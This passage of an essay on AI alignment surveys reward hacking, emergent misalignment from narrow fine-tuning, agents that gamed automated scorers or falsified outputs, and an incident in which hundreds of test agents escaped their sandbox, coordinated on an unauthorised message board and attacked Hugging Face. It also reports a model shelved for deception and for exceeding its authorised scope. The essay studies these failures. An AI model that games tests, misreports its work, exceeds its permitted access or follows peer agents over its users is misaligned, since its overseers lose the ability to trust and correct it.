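More capable models generally cheated more in these experiments, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (2026) seems to point the other way. It compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Stronger agents' scores fell less on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible ones.

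The two results are consistent if more skilled agents can do more tasks honestly but are no less likely to cheat on the rest. Suppose a weak agent can't do half its tasks honestly and cheats on 20% of those, or 10% of all its tasks. A stronger agent that can't do 5% of its tasks honestly but cheats on 76% of those would cheat on 3.8% overall. Its owner would see fewer cases of cheating, but they would occur on the hardest tasks, where she is least able to check the work.

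Better rewards and larger models both help reduce reward hacking. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested combinations of the two in models that read images as well as text. The lowest rate of reward hacking was 11.9%, with the largest model (32 billion parameters), the better reward design and clean data. Size alone did not make up for the worse design. A still better reward might lower the rate further, so these figures don't establish a minimum.

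### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also open a new gap. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

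The same answers did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the assistant's apparent intent. Both a narrow rule ("write insecure code") and a broad one ("harm the user") fitted the 6,000 examples, and the model seems to have moved partly towards the broad one. Here the inductive bias that lets models generalise from a few examples worked against the people training them.

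The effect was almost absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 13 models and found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, changed most, and the smallest models hardly changed. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size in eight open models. The results may be compatible, because the correlation in the 13 models comes mainly from those above 200 billion parameters, and an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters also found no significant trend.

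A small average shift can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, one model with 31 billion parameters shifted by only 0.079 on average across eight kinds of behaviour but by 0.425 on deception, and deception increased in all eight models. The measurements are also disputed. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, describes a small model that seemed to become misaligned after training on harmless data. Reading the model's answers showed that the usual method had wrongly counted some of them as misaligned.

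Emergent misalignment can be severe without being permanent. Betley and colleagues cite work in which later training on a small number of harmless examples, even from another field, notably reduced it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that further training partly or fully reversed the harm in models of three sizes. This limit therefore looks contingent, provided someone notices the problem.

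Misalignment may be harder to notice when no single round of training looks harmful. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own outputs, using a fixed cue such as the word "Excellent". The models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the increase was greater in larger models. The exception was the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which became slightly less willing.

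### Automated repair

If training can introduce such failures, it may also be able to remove them, and AI can now do part of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

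Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks by

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap to 100%. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't win by doing well on only one test. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

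The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases reduced the failure in longer conversations with an AI auditor. As with the coin, variety mattered, because the improvement didn't carry over to other benchmarks when the agents optimised only one.

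Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest.

In another test, closer to a developer's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using an early version that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt, with about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

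These improvements often left much of the gap in place. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of it. Because the agents had 48 hours and the training was short, the remaining gap is little evidence of a permanent limit. A more serious limitation is that agents can work on a failure only after someone knows about it and has a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which Baum and colleagues would expect an agent to learn to misbehave when unobserved.

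The agents were optimising a proxy too, and some of them gamed it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Repair also depends on knowing what is in the training data. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model given many attempts produced data that passed an automated safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned.

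### Which gaps shrink as models improve

The effect of model size differs between these failures, and even within one type of failure it depends on the attack and on how the developer trained the model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects earlier findings on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks that put examples in a long prompt needed fewer examples to work on larger models. But among models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters that had been through RLHF, testers found the larger ones harder to jailbreak. Another study found no correlation between size and vulnerability within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

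The experiments in this section sort roughly as follows:

| As models or datasets grow, the gap... | Examples |
|---|---|
| shrinks | Quality lost to over-optimisation, when the reward model grows or has more data; mistakes on questions with known answers; losses on hidden software tests |
| persists | Over-optimisation, when only the language model grows; running past the coin, while every training level has it on the right |
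| changes form | Mistakes on the hardest questions, which may become less consistent; cheating, which may concentrate on tasks the agent can't do honestly; damage from narrow training, which is most severe in some of the largest models |

Most gaps that shrink involve knowledge, skill, or a proxy that comes closer to its target. There is no similar reason to expect a larger model to stop exploiting a proxy that still rewards the wrong thing. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a result that fits this division, in which larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest.

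## Observations of deployed systems

Before language models, many researchers expected machines to fail because nobody could write down everything people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a genie. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out of the building. He also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, but he hadn't said so. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it goes on to flood the room. Soares thought this was fairly realistic for a fictional AI. In its technical agenda from the same year, MIRI considered it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, so it proposed having machines learn them.

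### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem look easier than MIRI had expected. MIRI called this part value identification, which means finding an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Anyone could now describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and usually get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. GPT-4 also generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said. Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a very capable AI to misunderstand people, and did not claim that GPT-4 cared about anyone.

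Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because a developer has to get them into the machine's preferences, and complex preferences are harder to instill than simple ones. An accurate model of those wishes elsewhere in the machine does not make them part of its preferences. Soares thought most of the difficulty lay in pointing a powerful AI at any goal, rather than in choosing the goal. He conceded that one possible reason for pessimism, an AI that had developed with little exposure to humanity, didn't apply to language models.

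Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked how GPT-4's answers would help. He argued that a program could telephone a random stranger and ask what was good, and nobody would think this had solved much of the alignment problem. Another participant objected that a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share the system's knowledge. This is a good reason to think a language model would be more convenient to consult, but it doesn't show that the rest of the system would follow the model's advice. If the system searched for the actions the language model rated highest, it would be optimising a proxy, with the loss of quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

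Much of the dispute turned on the difference between representing people's values, stating them on request and acting on them. With the hospital's letter, the three come apart as follows:

| The agent... | With the letter, this means that... | People can check by... |
|---|---|---|
| represents her values | something inside it distinguishes mail she would miss from mail she wouldn't | examining its internal states |
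| states them on request | it answers "yes" if someone asks whether she would mind losing the letter | asking it |
| acts on them | it keeps the letter even when deleting it would finish the job | watching what it does |

Barnett's evidence was mainly about whether a model could state values, while MIRI worried about whether it would act on them. The evidence still mattered because developers can use a model's stated judgements in training, which they couldn't do with knowledge it never expressed. GPT-4's ordinary helpfulness was also some evidence about how it acted. One participant asked what observation could show that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them.

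Someone who sided with MIRI argued that current models do care about their guardrails, but that it is unclear whether more powerful ones will do so robustly. A powerful model might also care about something else, generalise its training wrongly, or behave well only until someone optimised it much harder. On this view, a model that nobody could jailbreak, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs, would be a reason for optimism.

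Neither side has changed its view of powerful systems much. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's position that an AI far more capable than people is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what a typical person would want, but he remains very worried about future models. *An Alien Mind* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

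Barnett was right that the gap in understanding has narrowed a great deal, at least for everyday requests. The broom's mistake would be surprising in a leading model today. The dispute is now mostly about whether models will keep acting on what they understand as they become more capable and work longer without supervision.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone and without internet access, but some of them escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

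Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to find out how the test scored their work. Many had impossible tasks because the specified weakness could not give access to the flag.

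Many agents had already worked out their flag by a shortcut, but they wrongly believed a scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that the agents gained nothing on the test by continuing.

The agents' written reasoning is the most relevant evidence about the gap. In the transcripts METR checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

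In an example from OpenAI, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although no person had given any.

A few agents acted differently. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part. Another asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be social engineering. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. It found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

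The incident fits the definition of a gap in motivation because the agents recognised the limit, stated it without being asked, and then exceeded it. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes a model's behaviour, but the agents' actions contradicted their reasoning, so it's hard to explain those actions as a misunderstanding of the task.

Some commentators, including Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought the model had simply done what OpenAI asked. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in July that no agent had gone rogue, since these systems exist to get round restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. METR later found that the agents had distinguished the assigned target from Hugging Face in their own words, which counts against his first claim but not his charge of sloppiness. OpenAI acknowledges that it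 ran this test without the safeguards it uses for customers, and that its monitoring of models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. So the cheating was concentrated on tasks the agents couldn't do honestly, which is consistent with one interpretation of the controlled experiments. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or probe the system became more common, and training reinforced them. The gap in motivation therefore came at least partly from the specification,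 because it sometimes rewarded conduct that OpenAI didn't want.

The incident also complicates the prediction by Hägele and colleagues that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Agents did get in one another's way and sometimes crashed their own runs. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. Their errors didn't cancel out, because each agent could read what the others were doing.

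Afterwards, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. This suggests that most of the gap was contingent on the set-up. However, a hundredfold reduction applied to 700 agents would still leave seven, and a single agent started the message board that the rest then used.

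### GPT-6.1 Astra and Russell's response

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was held back because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done.

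Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance. That improvement may be hard to separate from the fault. A model that rarely stops to ask needs less help, but it has fewer chances to learn that it is about to do something its user doesn't want. One comparison between two models can't establish a trend, but it shows that a newer and more capable model can be worse in these respects.

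The following week, *The Information* interviewed Stuart Russell, who works on assistance games, in which the machine remains uncertain about what people want. The headline of its article *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributes that claim to him. His own comment on OpenAI's decision was "I think it's about time".

InternetUA's Ukrainian report of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), gives a narrower claim than the headline. Russell objected to the belief that the only solution is to build machines that are perfectly aligned with people and know exactly what they want. He called that goal unattainable and said he regretted introducing the term in 2014. He also thought it was a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to work alone.

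His reason is that a designer can foresee most of what might happen when a robot that can only move around a laboratory is told to go to the lift. A system with many more abilities can reach the same sort of goal in ways nobody considered, as King Midas found when he got what he had literally wished for. This is an argument against fixing an exact objective in advance. It doesn't settle how closely a system could match what people want if it kept learning from them, as Russell proposes.

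### From rules to reasons

Developers can't foresee every case, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now rely more on a model's judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The model should usually treat instructions as the best evidence of what someone wants, but it also has to consider what the person was trying to achieve. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models the reasons for its principles.

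Anthropic made a similar choice in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. For most other matters, it explains what Anthropic wants and why, on the theory that a model that understands the reasons will do better in cases nobody anticipated.

Anthropic also worries that training a model to follow a rigid rule could affect its behavior elsewhere. A model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even when this wouldn't help the person, might learn that it is the kind of system that puts protecting itself before helping people, and act that way in other situations. The concern is reasonable because models in controlled studies of narrow training did pick up broad tendencies from narrow examples.

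A rule against deleting hospital letters from an inbox would not cover a note from a pharmacy. Giving the agent a reason, such as that the owner can't replace a deleted message and may need it for her health, covers both. This works only if the agent shares people's assumptions about what they mind losing.

However, judgement is harder to check than obedience to a rule, and reasoning can lead a model away from what people want. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had reasons for carrying on, which is presumably why both companies keep some firm limits. A better explanation of the limit might not have helped those agents, because they had already described the limit correctly. In response, OpenAI changed its training as well as its wording, and it is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward it for asking or stopping when the task is broken.

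Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how much model specifications leave open in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. In over 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially.

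Some of this divergence is expected because companies want different things, so it doesn't by itself show a gap between what a developer meant and what its model did. Comparing models from the same company is more informative. Five OpenAI models had the same published specification, and when their answers diverged strongly, all five were 5 to 13 times more likely to violate it. Zhang and colleagues traced many of the divergent cases to principles that contradicted one another or could be interpreted in several ways. The models that judged compliance agreed with one another only moderately, which also suggests that the specification didn't make clear which answers complied.

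The requests were deliberately difficult, so the 70,000 divergent cases don't measure how often models would diverge in ordinary use. Both companies have also since rewritten the documents the study tested. A developer can repair each contradiction once someone finds it, although new ones may appear as models take on new kinds of work.

### What a record of behaviour can show

A long history of failure is weak evidence that a limit is permanent. For decades, no machine could follow an everyday instruction unless someone spelled out its unstated conditions, and then language models learned to do it within a few years. Reward hacking has also lasted a long time. In its account of the incident, OpenAI recalls a boat-racing agent from about a decade ago that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. Methods have changed a great deal since then, but developers still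 train agents on rewards that sometimes favor the wrong behavior, and this may be the only reason reward hacking has persisted.

Good behaviour has the opposite problem. If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance that it handles n requests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to about 5% when p is 3/n, so a clean record of n requests makes a higher failure rate than 3/n unlikely, but it can't exclude a lower one:

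| Requests without a failure | Highest failure rate that remains plausible | Failures per day at that rate, with a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | about one every three days |

The calculation assumes that future requests will resemble those in the record. ExploitGym combined impossible tasks, very large budgets and contact with hundreds of other agents, a combination few users would ever have given a model. Successfully tidying ten million inboxes would be little evidence of how a model would behave under those conditions. Models may also behave better in tests than in use. Großmann cites an experiment in which models refused more of the harmful requests in safety benchmarks after training on texts that described how such evaluations work.

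Counts of incidents are also difficult to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents went unnoticed. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents used inside AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by breaking out of restricted environments or covering their tracks. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company's test or to artificial experiments, but 44 would be an alarming number in a thousand tasks and a tiny one in a billion. At OpenAI, one team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that observation was. The company didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20.

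What the public sees also depends on which models companies release. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, so a study of released models would miss the one that did worse than its predecessor. Such a study would measure the combined effect of training models and choosing which to release. That combined effect is what matters to the owner of the inbox, if her agent's developer tests its models and withholds the bad ones, but it makes the training look more successful than it was.

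Even a complete record may be too long for people to read. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and at least 96 contained outputs that agents had falsified. The falsifications it found were small tests, mostly intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but it couldn't rule out others that were harder to detect. METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledged that it would have struggled to tell if that model had misled it.
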